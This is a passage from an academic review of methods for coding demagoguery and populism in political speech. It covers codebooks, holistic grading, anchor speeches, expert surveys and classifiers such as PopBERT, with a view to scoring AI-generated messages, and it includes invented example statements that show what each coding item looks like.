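Roberts-Miller borrows some rules from argumentation theory that a coder could apply. One is Bruce Ackerman's rule of consistency, which Bilbo broke by treating African American men with white wives as proof of what all African Americans wanted, while excusing white men who had done the same as individual sinners. Another comes from Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who object to claims that no evidence could disprove, such as "Frenchmen are essentially intolerant". Because the claim concerns an essence, a speaker can dismiss any number of tolerant Frenchmen as exceptions. They also hold, much as Aristotle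 did, that appeals to emotion should be relevant to the question. Roberts-Miller argues that Hitler's antisemitic speeches broke this rule because the hatred was irrelevant, and that they would have broken it even if he had spoken calmly.

She also allows for demagoguery without demagogues. Newspapers and broadcasters can reinforce hatred of an outgroup simply because alarm is profitable. The definition therefore suits messages with no leader behind them. But "motivates members of an ingroup to hate" describes an effect on the audience, which a coder can't observe in a text.

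Her later essay, *Characteristics of Demagoguery*, removes that problem. It says that demagogues treat public policy as a question of how, and how far, to punish the outgroup for the ingroup's problems, without asking whether to punish it. Debate shrinks to who belongs to which group, how evil the outgroup is and how severe the punishment should be. The 2005 article had already said that demagoguery could be unemotional and elite. The later essay adds that neither emotion nor populism distinguishes it, and gives the example of Laughlin's report for the 1924 Immigration Act, which looked rational because it was full of data. This matters for coding AI-generated text because a language model can argue for persecuting a minority in polite, well-organised paragraphs.

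Codebook writers could use the features in the essay that are visible in a text, such as double standards, claims of victimhood and metaphors of vermin or disease, but not authoritarianism or "naïve realism" (the belief that one sees the world exactly as it is), which are states of mind. They would also have to find their own examples because, as Jedd complains, the 2005 article doesn't quote any of its demagogues at length.

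### Counting demagogic frames in Trump's messages

Youmans and Bahador made one of the few attempts to code demagoguery systematically. They collected all 88 statements on the White House website and all 246 tweets by Donald Trump about Covid-19 between 29 January and 30 April 2020. They identified 3,941 frames in these texts. A frame was a phrase that presented the pandemic in a particular light, and a sentence could contain several.

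The codebook sorts frames into four categories. In each, "constitutional" frames fit a president's duty to promote the general welfare, and the rest count as demagogic:

| Category | Constitutional frames | Demagogic frames |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | A medical or technical matter | A social or political matter, such as a foreign virus |
| Causes | Nobody's fault; the nature of the virus | China or foreigners; other domestic actors; denial of Trump's own responsibility |
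| Moral judgements | Praise for health workers, companies or other countries; the government's duty to Americans; the difficulty of the situation | Praise for the Trump administration; criticism of other countries, governors, the media or Democrats |
| Solutions | Social distancing, vaccines, medical supplies, work with the states | Closing borders, pseudoscience, doing nothing |

One graduate student coded everything, and a second independently coded a quarter of the statements and all the tweets about Covid-19. Intercoder agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across the four categories in the statements and from 0.79 to 0.99 in the tweets. Five of the eight values reached the usual standard of 0.8, and agreement was lowest on the solutions category.

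Only 1,717 of Trump's frames, or 44%, were demagogic, though the researchers had expected most of them to be. His formal statements contained 1,536 demagogic frames and 2,058 constitutional ones, while his tweets contained slightly more demagogic frames than constitutional ones, 181 to 166. Demagogic frames dominated in late February and early March, when Trump began to speak about the virus regularly. His rhetoric became much more constitutional after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and demagogic frames increased again in April as public approval of his response fell.

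The weekly count of demagogic frames in tweets correlated with the count in statements at 0.67, compared with 0.4 for constitutional frames. Youmans and Bahador warn that thirteen weeks are too few for a reliable figure and found no significant correlations in the daily counts.

The alphas show that two people could agree on whether Trump was blaming a governor, but not that blaming a governor is demagogic. The researchers decided that when they designed the codebook. Some of their decisions concern policy or party more than rhetoric. A proposal to close the borders counts as demagogic however carefully the speaker argues for it. The codebook has a code for criticism of Democrats but none for criticism of Republicans, so researchers would have to rewrite it before using it on a Democratic president. Scores from the two versions might not be comparable.

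Youmans and Bahador acknowledge other problems with their coding. They counted every mention of a vaccine as constitutional, even when Trump promised one too soon, and every statement that the virus was China's fault as demagogic, even when he may only have been describing where it emerged. Their codes also could not separate demagoguery from populism. They thought the difference depended on whether the speaker was a leader or a member of the public, and an AI-generated message may have no such speaker.

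Other attempts are harder to use. *A Contemporary Examination of Demagogic Techniques*, a thesis on the 2008 US presidential campaign, applies Martha Haun's 1971 theory. It found that John McCain and Barack Obama both used demagogic techniques in their speeches, but in distinct patterns. This could mean that both candidates were sometimes demagogic or that the techniques are common in all campaigning. Haun's theory also covers the speaker's psychology and historical circumstances, so only part of it could apply to AI-generated text.

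*The Enemy from Within* (Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan, 2025) is a larger study of a related concept, delegitimisation, meaning attacks on the legitimacy of political actors. Human annotators marked 17.4% of its 10,410 Hebrew sentences, taken from parliamentary speeches, Facebook posts and news outlets, as delegitimising. The best language model reached an F1 of 0.74 against their labels. Speakers who call their rivals traitors are often both delegitimising and demagogic. But a speaker can blame a drought on foreign farm workers without questioning any politician's legitimacy, so a measure of delegitimisation would miss much of what a demagoguery score should include.

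### Experiments with demagogic speeches

Most work on demagoguery describes speeches that already exist. Dono, D'Amore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining psychological effects of demagogic discourse on perceived threat and political intolerance*, wrote their own, and so had to decide what to put in them. They settled on three elements:

1. The speaker presents outgroups as threats and openly degrades them.
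2. The speaker breaks political etiquette by insulting rivals and attacking their morals.
3. The speaker makes accusations against pillars of democracy, especially the media.

A footnote makes an exception for moral language about a real grievance, provided that the charge refers to a specific and verifiable wrong. Demagogues use such language whenever they mention the other side. Similarly, a politician may criticise a particular outlet for publishing false news, but casting doubt on the press in general without evidence of corruption is demagogic. This rule excludes much of the protest rhetoric that the older definitions classed as demagogic.

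The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either a demagogic or a moderate speech by an unnamed leader. They adapted the demagogic speeches from Trump's tweets. The moderate speeches argued against the same group but called for dialogue and defended a free press. The speeches in Spain were about rent regulation and used fictional groups on each side. In the United States, a right-wing leader criticised Black Lives Matter, and a left-wing leader criticised the alt-right, a far-right movement. In the first two experiments, some participants read a speech by a leader from their own side and others read one by an opponent. In the third, everyone read a speech by a leader from broadly their own side.

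Afterwards, participants rated how much the speech made them feel their values were under threat. They also named the political group they disliked most and said how much freedom of speech it should have, as a measure of political tolerance. The table gives the effects of the demagogic speech as differences between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The figures for the American experiments are approximate conversions from the reported results.

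| Experiment | Participants | Value threat | Political tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Spain | 310 | 0.38 higher | 0.27 lower |
| 2, United States | 309 | About 0.45 higher | No clear difference |
| 3, United States | 380 | No clear difference; about 0.2 to 0.3 higher after adjustment | No clear difference |

The effect on value threat was about the same whether or not the leader shared the participant's ideology. The evidence from the third experiment is weaker, because the effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' support for the leader, which they measured after participants had read the speech. If the speech had changed that support, the adjustment could have distorted the comparison.

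In both American experiments, the effect of the demagogic speech on tolerance depended on how satisfied participants were with democracy. Each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale moved the effect about 0.25 points towards intolerance. Dono and colleagues suggest that the speech made satisfied people less tolerant and dissatisfied people more tolerant. Only the claim about dissatisfied people is well supported. Their tolerance rose by 0.6 points in the third experiment, but the fall among satisfied people was not statistically significant in either experiment.

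The most useful finding for measurement is that the researchers could write the same style for the left and the right, and that readers on both sides reacted to it. This is some evidence that the three elements together describe something real, but little evidence about any of them separately, because every demagogic speech contained all three. No one coded the speeches. The researchers asked participants how confrontational or conciliatory the tone was to check that the two kinds of speech differed as intended, but a speech can be harsh without being demagogic.

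### A draft list of items

Together, these definitions suggest nine items that a coder could mark as present or absent. The examples are invented and set in a valley short of water.

| Item | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Blames a whole group for a problem | "The reservoir is empty because the second-home owners drained it." | "According to the meters, second homes used 30% of the water in July." |
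| Gives a group a bad nature that no evidence could disprove | "Farmers are greedy by nature, and the generous ones are pretending." | "Four farms took more than their quota." |
| Describes a group as vermin, a disease or a danger | "The newcomers are an infection in this valley." | "The pipes can serve only half as many people as now live here." |
| Offers punishment of a group in place of a remedy | "Make the landlords suffer and we'll have water again." | "Fine any landlord who leaves a leak for more than a month." |
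| Treats disagreement as disloyalty | "Anyone who asks for figures is working for them." | "My opponent's figures leave out the cost of pumping." |
| Judges the same conduct differently in different groups | "We water our gardens because we've earned it. They do it because they're thieves." | "Nobody should water a garden in August, and that includes me." |
| Insults a rival instead of answering | "The mayor is a liar and a drunk." | "In May the mayor called the dam sound. The inspectors had reported a crack in April." |
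| Condemns the press or the courts as a whole | "Every newspaper in the country is in on it." | "The *Courier* printed the wrong figure on Monday and hasn't corrected it." |
| Relies on evidence that nobody else may see | "I have a list of the people stealing our water, but I can't show it to you." | "The water board published the list on Tuesday." |

The first six items follow Roberts-Miller's work, and the third also reflects the first element of Dono and colleagues' definition. The items on rivals and the press come from the other two elements of that definition. The last item comes from Law & Liberty's account of private knowledge.

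Nobody has tested whether coders can apply these items reliably. Two of the items resemble categories in Youmans and Bahador's codebook that have been tested. Alpha was 0.90 for statements and 0.99 for tweets in the category that includes blaming foreigners or other domestic actors, and 0.82 and 0.80 in the one that includes criticism of the media. But those coders only had to notice that Trump was blaming somebody. Coders using the new items must also decide whether the blame is aimed at a whole group or at the press in general, which is harder. The other seven items lack even this indirect support as signs of demagoguery.

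The item on double standards will probably be among the least reliable. Roberts-Miller reports that students notice the inconsistency in a demagogic argument more easily when they know the outgroup's arguments, and have great difficulty noticing it when they already accept the speaker's portrayal of the outgroup. Coders are likely to have the same trouble. If most of them dislike landlords, they may overlook a double standard about landlords but notice one about migrants. A team with mixed politics would at least produce disagreements that the researchers could investigate.

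No item names a particular group, so the items apply equally to farmers, migrants and landlords. This avoids the main fault in Youmans and Bahador's codebook but leaves coders to decide what a group is. A simple rule would count any set of people the speaker blames because of who they are, including a political party's voters, and exclude a named person or a committee criticised for its decisions.

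Coders also need a rule for combining the items. If demagoguery means turning a policy question into hostility towards an outgroup, a coder could require the first item and at least one of the next five, because blame by itself may be only a careless generalisation about second homes. The last three items don't require an outgroup, so a message that insults the mayor and accuses every newspaper of lying would not count. Dono and colleagues might count it, because their definition includes both kinds of attack. Researchers should therefore publish the items separately, as with the components of populism.

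The exception for specific and verifiable wrongs creates a problem with language models, which can invent details. A message that gives the date of a mayor's speech and the month of an inspectors' report looks verifiable, and a coder who reads only the text would apply the exception. If the model made up the report, the message is false and may be defamatory, but it still has the form of an ordinary accusation. Researchers should check facts separately instead of adding accuracy to the demagoguery score, because otherwise a model that had only become more accurate could appear to have become less demagogic.

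### Populist, demagogic, both or neither

Law & Liberty treats populism as a set of ideas about politics and demagoguery as a way of speaking. Populists can argue with care, as Senator Robert La Follette did in his analysis of American inequality in the early twentieth century. People who distrust the masses can also be demagogues. In 1808 John Adams applied the word to Alexander Hamilton, one of the least populist of the American founders, and insisted that "aristocratical demagogues" were as dangerous as democratic ones. Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez combined populism and demagoguery when he described politics as a contest between patriots and "the enemies of the homeland".

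Four more messages from the valley show the possible combinations:

| | Not demagogic | Demagogic |
|---|---|---|
| **Populist** | "Decent people built this reservoir, and the crooks who run this valley have been selling permits to each other. It belongs to the people. My bill would publish every permit and put the water board up for election." | "Decent people built this reservoir, and the crooks who run this valley gave it to the newcomers. The newcomers foul everything they touch. Drive them out and the people will have water again." |
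| **Not populist** | "The reservoir is 40% full. I would ban garden watering until October. My opponent would buy water from the next county, which costs more." | "Leave the reservoir to the engineers, who understand it. The hill families have poisoned it, because filth is in their nature. We'll have clean water when they are gone." |

The message about the engineers is elitist, but it is also demagogic because it blames a whole group, treats the group as bad by nature and proposes removing it as the remedy. The first populist message harshly criticizes those in power, but it accuses them of something a reader could check and proposes a change that others could debate.

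Populism is hardest to distinguish from demagoguery when the elite is the outgroup. Roberts-Miller notes that demagogues often describe outgroups as richer, sneakier or better organised than the ingroup, so bankers or landlords can be scapegoats as easily as immigrants can. The left-wing speech about rents in the earlier city election called the property funds "parasites" and anyone who dealt with them a traitor, so under the rule above it would count as both populist and demagogic. Coders would miss this if they looked only for hostility to minorities. If they treated every attack on the rich as scapegoating, they would also code the message about the permits as demagogic.

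## Grading a whole text for populism

Researchers can measure populism with holistic grading, in which a trained coder reads a whole text and gives it one score, usually from 0 to 2. *Is Chávez Populist?* (Hawkins 2009) applied the method to speeches by heads of government to compare Venezuela's president with leaders elsewhere. Jung and colleagues, Hawkins himself among them, call it the "gold standard" for measuring populism.

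Examiners had long graded student essays holistically, giving one overall mark instead of counting errors. Poblete calls the method a mixed approach because coders interpret a text as a literary critic might but then give it a number.

### Why coders read to the end

A populist speech can describe the good people and the scheming elite in passages that are far apart. A president might praise the nation's farmers in the first minute, describe a secret deal in the tenth and let the audience connect the two. A coder who saw only one of those passages would miss the connection.

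A speech that ends with an attack on the oligarchy is less populist if it also spends twenty minutes on pension rules and describes the other party's objections fairly. The scale therefore covers both how strong the populism is and how consistent it is. Jung and colleagues describe a 0 as little or no populism, a 1 as clear populism that is either inconsistent or mild in tone, and a 2 as strong populism throughout. Coders can use decimals. A 1 could describe a speech with a few furious passages or one that is mildly populist throughout.

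### Six categories and their opposites

Coders look for six features of populism, each with a pluralist counterpart. The descriptions below draw on Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser's (2017) account of populist and pluralist discourse in *The Ideational Approach to Populism*.

| Category | Populist speech | Pluralist speech |
|---|---|---|
| Manichaean vision | Politics is a struggle between good and evil. | Opponents can have good reasons, and many problems are nobody's fault. |
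| Cosmic proportions | Today's dispute is part of a struggle that spans history or the world. | The dispute has practical and limited consequences. |
| Populist notion of the people | Ordinary citizens are one virtuous body with one will. | Citizens disagree, and majorities change from issue to issue. |
| Elite as conspiring evil | A minority secretly works against the people for its own gain. | Opponents are rivals, and there is no evil minority. |
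| Systemic change | The minority has captured the system, so the people must overturn it. | Particular laws or policies need changing. |
| "Anything goes" attitude | Such an enemy doesn't deserve the protection of the usual rules. | Rights and procedures protect everyone, including opponents. |

The first, third and fourth categories are Manichaean framing, people-centrism and anti-elitism. The other categories tend to follow from these three. Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser argue, for example, that populists care little for democratic institutions and minority rights because they want the popular will carried out at once and consider their opponents diabolical.

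Coders judge how close the whole speech comes to the populist ideal rather than adding up the six categories, and some features count for more than others. The rubric, which Hawkins printed as an appendix to *Venezuela's Chavismo and Populism in Comparative Perspective*, requires a speech to invoke a popular will. A speech about good and evil that doesn't invoke one is not populist, however fierce it is.

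### The anchor speeches

Coders learn what the numbers mean from anchor texts, which are examples with agreed scores. Hawkins's training set had seven of these texts. The scores and occasions below come from Jung and colleagues, and the last column explains each score using the rubric.

| Score | Speaker | Occasion | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Tony Blair | Meeting of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | No struggle between a people and an elite |
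| 0.0 | George W. Bush | Address to Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Good against evil, but the evil is foreign terrorism and no elite has robbed the people of power |
| 0.3 | Barack Obama | State of the Union address | Traces of populism in a mostly pluralist speech |
| 1.0 | Stephen Harper | Address on Canada's Federal Accountability Act | Clear populism, but the remedy is an ordinary law |
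| 1.5 | Sarah Palin | Tea Party convention | Ordinary Americans against a governing class, though not at full strength throughout |
| 1.7 | Robert Mugabe | World Summit on Sustainable Development | Strong populism in most of the speech, with a largely foreign elite as the enemy |
| 2.0 | Evo Morales | Speech after an uprising in Bolivia | All or nearly all of the populist categories, throughout |

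Bush's speech is probably the most instructive, because a coder who confused fierce language with populism would give it a high score. He told other countries that they were either with the United States or with the terrorists, which is starkly Manichaean. Mugabe's speech shows that the elite can be outside the country. He told Blair to keep his England and let Mugabe keep his Zimbabwe.

The anchors are politically mixed. Blair and Bush, from opposite sides, both score zero, and the three highest scores include Palin on the right and Morales on the left. Coders who gave high scores only to the side they disliked would not reproduce these scores.

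But no anchor falls between 0.3 and 1.0, where many ordinary campaign speeches probably belong. Two coders could agree that a speech was more populist than Obama's and less populist than Harper's and still give it scores half a point apart. When Jung and colleagues adapted the materials for language models, they added three anchors, two of them in this gap.

### Training the coders

An early experiment in essay marking shows why graders need anchors and training. Readers from six fields sorted student papers into nine piles by "general merit" and had to decide for themselves what merit meant. The reliability of their marks was only 0.31.

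Team Populism, a network of scholars from Europe and the Americas, has put its training for coders online. *Training*, by Castanho Silva, Dzebo and colleagues, begins with a basic course designed for speeches by presidents and prime ministers. Coders must take an additional course to code party manifestos or speeches by US governors, and they can ask the team for feedback. In one exercise, Team Populism's *Step 8*, coders review completed rubrics for speeches by Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, George Bush and Marco Rubio.

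According to Jung and colleagues, coders also have to know enough about politics to recognise subtle rhetoric. Collecting the speeches to be graded can be slow. Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser spent more than a year per country gathering presidential speeches from Argentina, Chile and Peru from 1900 to 2000. Their assistants searched national archives and university libraries and photographed each speech.

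### Four speeches per leader

Leaders adapt their rhetoric to the audience, so researchers sample four types of speech. A campaign speech is addressed to voters, a ribbon-cutting speech to a small domestic audience at an opening or commemoration, and an international speech to foreigners. The fourth is a famous speech, one that circulated widely. Jung and colleagues give the average human scores for three leaders:

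| Leader | Campaign | Ribbon-cutting | International | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
| Milo Đukanović, Montenegro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| David Cameron, United Kingdom | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Erdoğan averages about 1.5 if the four speeches count equally, but a researcher who had only the international speech would have scored him close to Cameron. The same problem arises when researchers compare AI-generated messages with politicians' speeches. If the messages are all campaign appeals, the fair comparison is with campaign speeches, since a leader's overall average also includes speeches to foreign diplomats.

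### The Global Populism Database

The largest collection of these scores is Hawkins, Aguilar and colleagues' *Global Populism Database* (2019). The first version, described in *Measuring Populist Discourse* (2019), covered 215 leaders in 66 countries. The second covers 241 presidents and prime ministers in 74 countries, with 1,240 speeches from 324 terms of office, mostly between 2000 and 2022. That averages 3.8 speeches per term, so most terms probably have all four types. Team Populism has since released version 2.1, with more leaders and countries. Dzebo, Jenne and colleagues' *Replication data for US governors populism database* (2025) applies the method below the national level, to 400 speeches from 100 governors' terms.

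One or two people coded each speech in the database. If only one did, agreement can't be calculated for that speech, and any mistake the coder made directly affects the score. Published agreement figures are good where they exist. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for speeches by European and North American leaders, and 0.76 when coders used the same method to score nationalism for the first time.

Agreement figures for single countries can be misleading. Jung and colleagues report an alpha of 0.955 for Erdoğan's four speeches but 0 for both Cameron's and Đukanović's. They attribute the zeros to a lack of variation, since nearly every score was 0, and not to conflict between coders. This is right for Cameron, whose two coders agreed exactly on three speeches and differed by 0.1 on the fourth. But one of Đukanović's coders gave his famous speech 0 and the other gave it 1, a difference of half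 the scale. Alpha is 0 in both cases because each pair of coders disagreed on one speech out of four and agreed on 0 for the rest. The database records Đukanović's speech as 0.5, a score that neither coder chose. Readers need to see the individual scores as well as alpha.

### What expert surveys can check

Researchers can also measure populism by asking experts about parties. The Populism and Political Parties Expert Survey (POPPA) went to 294 country experts in 2018 and covered 250 parties in 28 European countries, according to Team Populism's *Publications*. The Varieties of Democracy project's V-Party dataset covers parties around the world since 1970 and includes questions on anti-elitism and people-centrism. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, experts rate how important anti-elite rhetoric is to each European party, but this rhetoric is only one part of populism.

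Researchers can check text scores against these surveys by averaging the scores of each party's speeches or manifestos and seeing whether the parties that experts consider most populist also have the highest averages. Jung and colleagues report that holistic grading has matched expert judgements more closely than competing methods, but they don't give a correlation. The Global Populism Database is also hard to compare with surveys of parties, because it covers heads of government and many populist parties have never led a government.

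A close match between text scores and expert ratings would not prove the text scores valid, since both could reflect the parties' reputations. In *When Correlation Is Not Enough*, Jankowski and Huber examined a machine-learning method that predicted parties' populism from their manifestos. Its creators had relied on correlations with expert ratings to validate it, but Jankowski and Huber ran further checks and concluded that the method was unsuitable for scoring texts.

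An expert survey cannot replace reading the texts either. Experts judge a party from everything they know about it, including its leaders, history and behaviour in office, so every text from that party would get the same rating. Erdoğan's campaign speech, for example, would count as no more populist than his speech to foreigners. An AI-generated message may not come from a party. Jung and colleagues add that experts may compare a party only with its domestic rivals, so a rating of 7 in one country might not mean the same as a 7 in another. Anchor speeches from several continents are meant to give coders a common standard.

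### Where one score can mislead

A single populism score doesn't show which component produced it. Rajasooriar and Hawkins (2026), in *More of the Same?*, had three coders grade 25 of Trump's campaign speeches and two debates. His average was 0.8 in 2016 and 1.0 in 2024, not a statistically significant difference. The coders also scored anti-elitism and people-centrism separately, and those scores explain the middling averages. Trump attacked elites strongly but praised the people less strongly and less consistently, often glorifying himself as their representative instead. Rajasooriar and Hawkins call this "half-populist". Savin and Treisman similarly find populist elements in Trump's speeches but few mentions of "the people".

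Separate scores for each component largely solve this problem, though they make more work for the coders. The Trump scores also suggest that coders let strong anti-elitism make up for weak people-centrism, even though the definition requires both. Under the minimum rule, his overall score would have been the lower of his two component scores.

Coders may also be influenced by knowing who is speaking. Removing the name seldom helps, because anyone who knows a country's politics well enough to code its speeches will recognise the president. Erdoğan's coders surely knew his reputation, yet they gave the international speech only 0.2, which is some evidence that reputation doesn't determine the score. It could still affect closer cases. AI-generated messages often have no famous speaker, but coders can still tell from the policies which side a message is on.

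Critics might add that the results depend on the training. The usual reply is that the anchors and course materials are public, so others can repeat the training and see whether they get the same scores. This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but it does less to show that they are valid, because coders who learned from the same seven speeches will also share any mistakes in how those speeches were scored.

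### Grading a short statement

The following invented statement is exactly 150 words long. The speaker is running for governor:

> In 2019 the state sold our bridge to a toll company, and nobody asked you. Since then the toll has gone from two dollars to nine. Nurses, roofers and bakers pay it before sunrise, and they are the ones who keep this state running. The insiders who signed that contract met in private, took jobs with the company afterwards, and counted on you being too tired to notice. You noticed. Working people here have always known right from wrong, and they want their bridge back. My opponent says breaking the contract would cost too much, and that is a fair concern. I have asked the state auditor for a figure and will publish it before you vote. If the courts say we must pay the company for it, we'll pay. But the people never agreed to sell that bridge, and next year it should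 be theirs again.

A coder might reason as follows:

- **Manichaean vision:** Partly present. Working people know right from wrong and the insiders evidently don't, but the opponent has asked "a fair question", so there is room for honest disagreement.
- **Cosmic proportions:** Absent. The story is about one bridge and began in 2019. The word "always" is too little to turn it into a historic struggle.
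- **Populist notion of the people:** Strong. Working people are virtuous and want one thing. The speaker doesn't consider that some of them might prefer to keep the toll and avoid the cost of breaking the contract.
- **Elite as conspiring evil:** Fairly strong. The insiders met secretly, profited and relied on the public's exhaustion. A stricter coder might object that they are only the people who signed one contract, and that the jobs they took are a matter of record.
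- **Systemic change:** Weak. The speaker wants to reverse one sale and doesn't say that the whole system is corrupt.
- **"Anything goes" attitude:** Absent. The speaker promises to publish the auditor's figure and obey the courts, which is clearly pluralist.

The coder then compares the whole statement with the anchors. The statement scores well above Obama's 0.3 because a good people and a scheming minority are central to it. Like Harper's speech, it combines a clear complaint about insiders with a lawful remedy, so about 1.0 seems right. Another coder might give it 0.8 because of the doubt about the insiders. Without the three sentences on the opponent, the auditor and the courts, the statement would be closer to Palin's 1.5.

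### What is lost in a paragraph

Those three sentences contain 46 words, nearly a third of the statement. In a speech of 2,000 words they would be about 2%, and a coder might barely notice them. One polite or angry remark can therefore change a short text's score a lot. The scale also loses much of its meaning for short texts, because a speaker has little opportunity to be inconsistent in 150 words. A single burst of anger can raise a short message's score to 2, while a long speech with the same outburst would score much lower.

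Short texts may not have room for some of the categories. A candidate who would have described a century of betrayal in a speech may have to leave it out of a text message, so the absence of cosmic proportions is weak evidence of how populist the candidate is. Short texts also lack context. If the passage about the bridge came from a longer speech, earlier paragraphs might have identified the insiders as the whole political class or as two officials who had since gone to prison.

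All seven anchors are speeches, so coders have no agreed example of what a 1.0 looks like in a paragraph. They could apply the existing scale to paragraphs, but the alpha of 0.84 would no longer measure how well they agreed. Populism researchers already treat some other kinds of text separately. Manifestos have their own training course, and in 2020 Kaitlen Cassell developed a different method for tweets, with six coding categories. Cassell tried it on eighteen candidates in five countries and compared the results with the Global Populism Database. Researchers who want to grade short AI-generated messages would need to do similar work, starting with a set of short anchor texts and a new test of agreement between coders.

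## Counting populist sentences and words

Researchers can see which passages produced a text's score if they divide the text into paragraphs, sentences, clauses or words, label each piece and add up the labels. Readers can then look up the pieces behind a high score and dispute their labels one at a time.

### Paragraphs and word lists

Jagers and Walgrave defined populism as a communication style and applied that definition by hand-coding the television broadcasts of six Belgian parties, according to *PopBERT. Detecting Populism and Its Host Ideologies in the German Bundestag* (Erhard, Hanke and colleagues, 2024). Jagers apparently did all the coding alone, in which case there is no measure of agreement between coders.

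In 2011, Matthijs Rooduijn and Teun Pauwels compared two ways of measuring populism in party manifestos. Human coders marked populist passages, and a computer counted words from a list. The coders found few such passages. Jankowski and Huber (2023) report in *When Correlation Is Not Enough* that the share was only about 15% in even the most populist manifesto. Rooduijn and Pauwels proposed the word list to address two weaknesses in earlier work, the low reliability of holistic grading and Jagers and Walgrave's neglect of validity.

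A word list, or dictionary, is perfectly reliable because a computer counts the same words the same way every time, but it is less clear that these are the right words to count. Erhard and colleagues point out that lists can't account for negation, idioms or words whose meaning depends on context, and that nobody has a rule for when a list is complete. Rooduijn and Pauwels's Dutch list had 14 general words and 7 tied to Dutch politics. A list Pauwels made for Belgian parties included "absurd", "admit" and "truth", which any party might use.

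Researchers can also use a word list to find candidate passages and then read them. Bart Bonikowski and Noam Gidron did this with US presidential campaign speeches, and their coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70. Reading the passages removes false positives, but the method can still miss populist passages that contain none of the listed words.

Bonikowski later studied campaign speeches from 1952 to 2020 with Yuchen Luo and Oscar Stuhler. Chalkidis and colleagues report that this team labelled 2,224 paragraphs by hand and trained a classifier, a program that learns to label new text from labelled examples. The team chose paragraphs because they thought sentences were too small and whole speeches contained too much unrelated material. They counted a speech as populist if at least one of its paragraphs was.

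Counting a text as populist if it has at least one populist paragraph makes long texts look more populist. If every paragraph independently had a 5% chance of being populist, about 40% of ten-paragraph speeches and 87% of forty-paragraph speeches would count as populist, compared with 5% of one-paragraph text messages.

### Clauses

In 2018 Aslanidis proposed coding the clause, a verb with its subject and object. Populists constantly talk about "we" and "they", but so does everyone else, so counting those words can't distinguish populist sentences from others. The word "they" appears both in "They decide without consulting us", which may be an attack on an elite, and in "They are also people", which is not.

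In this method, coders read the whole text at least twice to work out who "we" and "they" are. They then decide, clause by clause, whether the actor is the people or the elite in the populist sense. Aslanidis tried it on manifestos from protest movements of the Great Recession. Coders reached only moderate agreement even on whether a clause had an actor, largely because they disagreed about vague subjects such as "society" and "humanity".

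A published reply welcomed the method but objected that it ignores most of the clause. For example, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said in 2016 that Hungarians could not allow Brussels to place itself above the law. He was declaring something impossible, and in the surrounding sentences he gave security as the reason. The reply analyzed 333 claims about what is possible, impossible or unavoidable, taken from 228 of Orbán's speeches. The odds that a claim declared something impossible were about twice as high in populist statements as in others, and the odds that it gave security as a reason were 2.5 times as high.

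Two coders agreed well on whether Orbán's "we" was populist (0.85 after correcting for chance, over 320 cases). Agreement on "they" was 0.83, but over only 13 cases. This kind of coding doesn't improve a populism score, but it could distinguish two models with the same score if one model's messages contained mostly prohibitions and the other's mostly promises.

### A classifier for the German parliament

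Erhard and colleagues built PopBERT, a classifier that labels single German sentences for anti-elitism and people-centrism. They started from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words using the words on either side. Such a model needs fewer labelled examples than one trained from scratch.

Five political science students spent five and a half months labelling 8,795 sentences from speeches in the Bundestag, the German parliament, between 2013 and 2021. They could apply either label only if the sentence used moralising language, a rule meant to separate populism from reasoned criticism of elites. When they applied one, they also noted any left-wing or right-wing ideology that came with it. The 2023 preprint of *PopBERT* gives these figures:

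| Label | Agreement among the five coders (Fleiss' kappa) | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| People-centrism | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Left-wing ideology | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Right-wing ideology | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance, so the agreement is poor, especially on people-centrism. Discussions with the coders showed that they disagreed most about what counted as moralising.

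PopBERT could still reach an F1 of 0.85 because of how the researchers combined the labels. They treated a sentence as anti-elitist if even one of the five coders did, so the classifier learned to predict whether any coder would label a sentence that way. If each coder independently mislabeled 5% of neutral sentences this way, 23% of all neutral sentences would be treated as anti-elitist.

Erhard and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that populism has no single correct reading and that a majority vote would discard the less common ones. This is reasonable for a study of how people read speeches, but risky for a measure that should treat parties alike, since one coder who hears contempt in everything a particular party says can decide the labels alone. Chalkidis and colleagues call the rule highly permissive and blame it for the low agreement. The rule is highly permissive, but it can't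 have lowered agreement, because kappa is calculated from the coders' separate labels, before the rule combines them.

The F1 also comes from a sample for which the researchers deliberately sought likely and ambiguous cases, so at least one coder saw anti-elitism in 37% of the labelled sentences. The published classifier found it in 7.4% of all 1.26 million sentences from the period. False alarms tend to make up a larger share of the flagged sentences when true cases are rarer, but ordinary sentences may be easier to classify than ambiguous ones. Only a test on randomly chosen sentences would show which effect is larger.

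PopBERT's party averages matched expert surveys well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87, but the comparison covered only six parties. It also recognised at least one component of populism in 16 of 17 statements that other researchers had published as examples of it. Because all 17 statements were chosen as populist, this test doesn't measure how often the classifier mislabels other text as populist.

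One example in the PopBERT preprint suggests that the classifier sometimes mistakes ordinary attacks on rival parties for anti-elitism. It gives "The opposition is already on an intellectual summer break" an anti-elitism score of 0.99, although the sentence mocks rival parties and doesn't condemn an elite as a self-serving group. A classifier that counts such jibes partly measures how rude politicians are to each other, so a party that attacks its rivals more often will look more populist.

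### Trump's 2016 speeches

Chalkidis and colleagues created a similar dataset in English from 70 of Donald Trump's speeches in the 2016 campaign. Four Yale undergraduates labelled 15,025 sentences, which averaged about 15 words:

| Label | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13,910 | 92.6% |
| Anti-elitism | 826 | 5.5% |
| People-centrism | 517 | 3.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 228 sentences, about 1.5% of the total, have both populist labels, meaning they praise the people and condemn the elite. Such sentences are rare even though the speeches are by a politician famous for populism.
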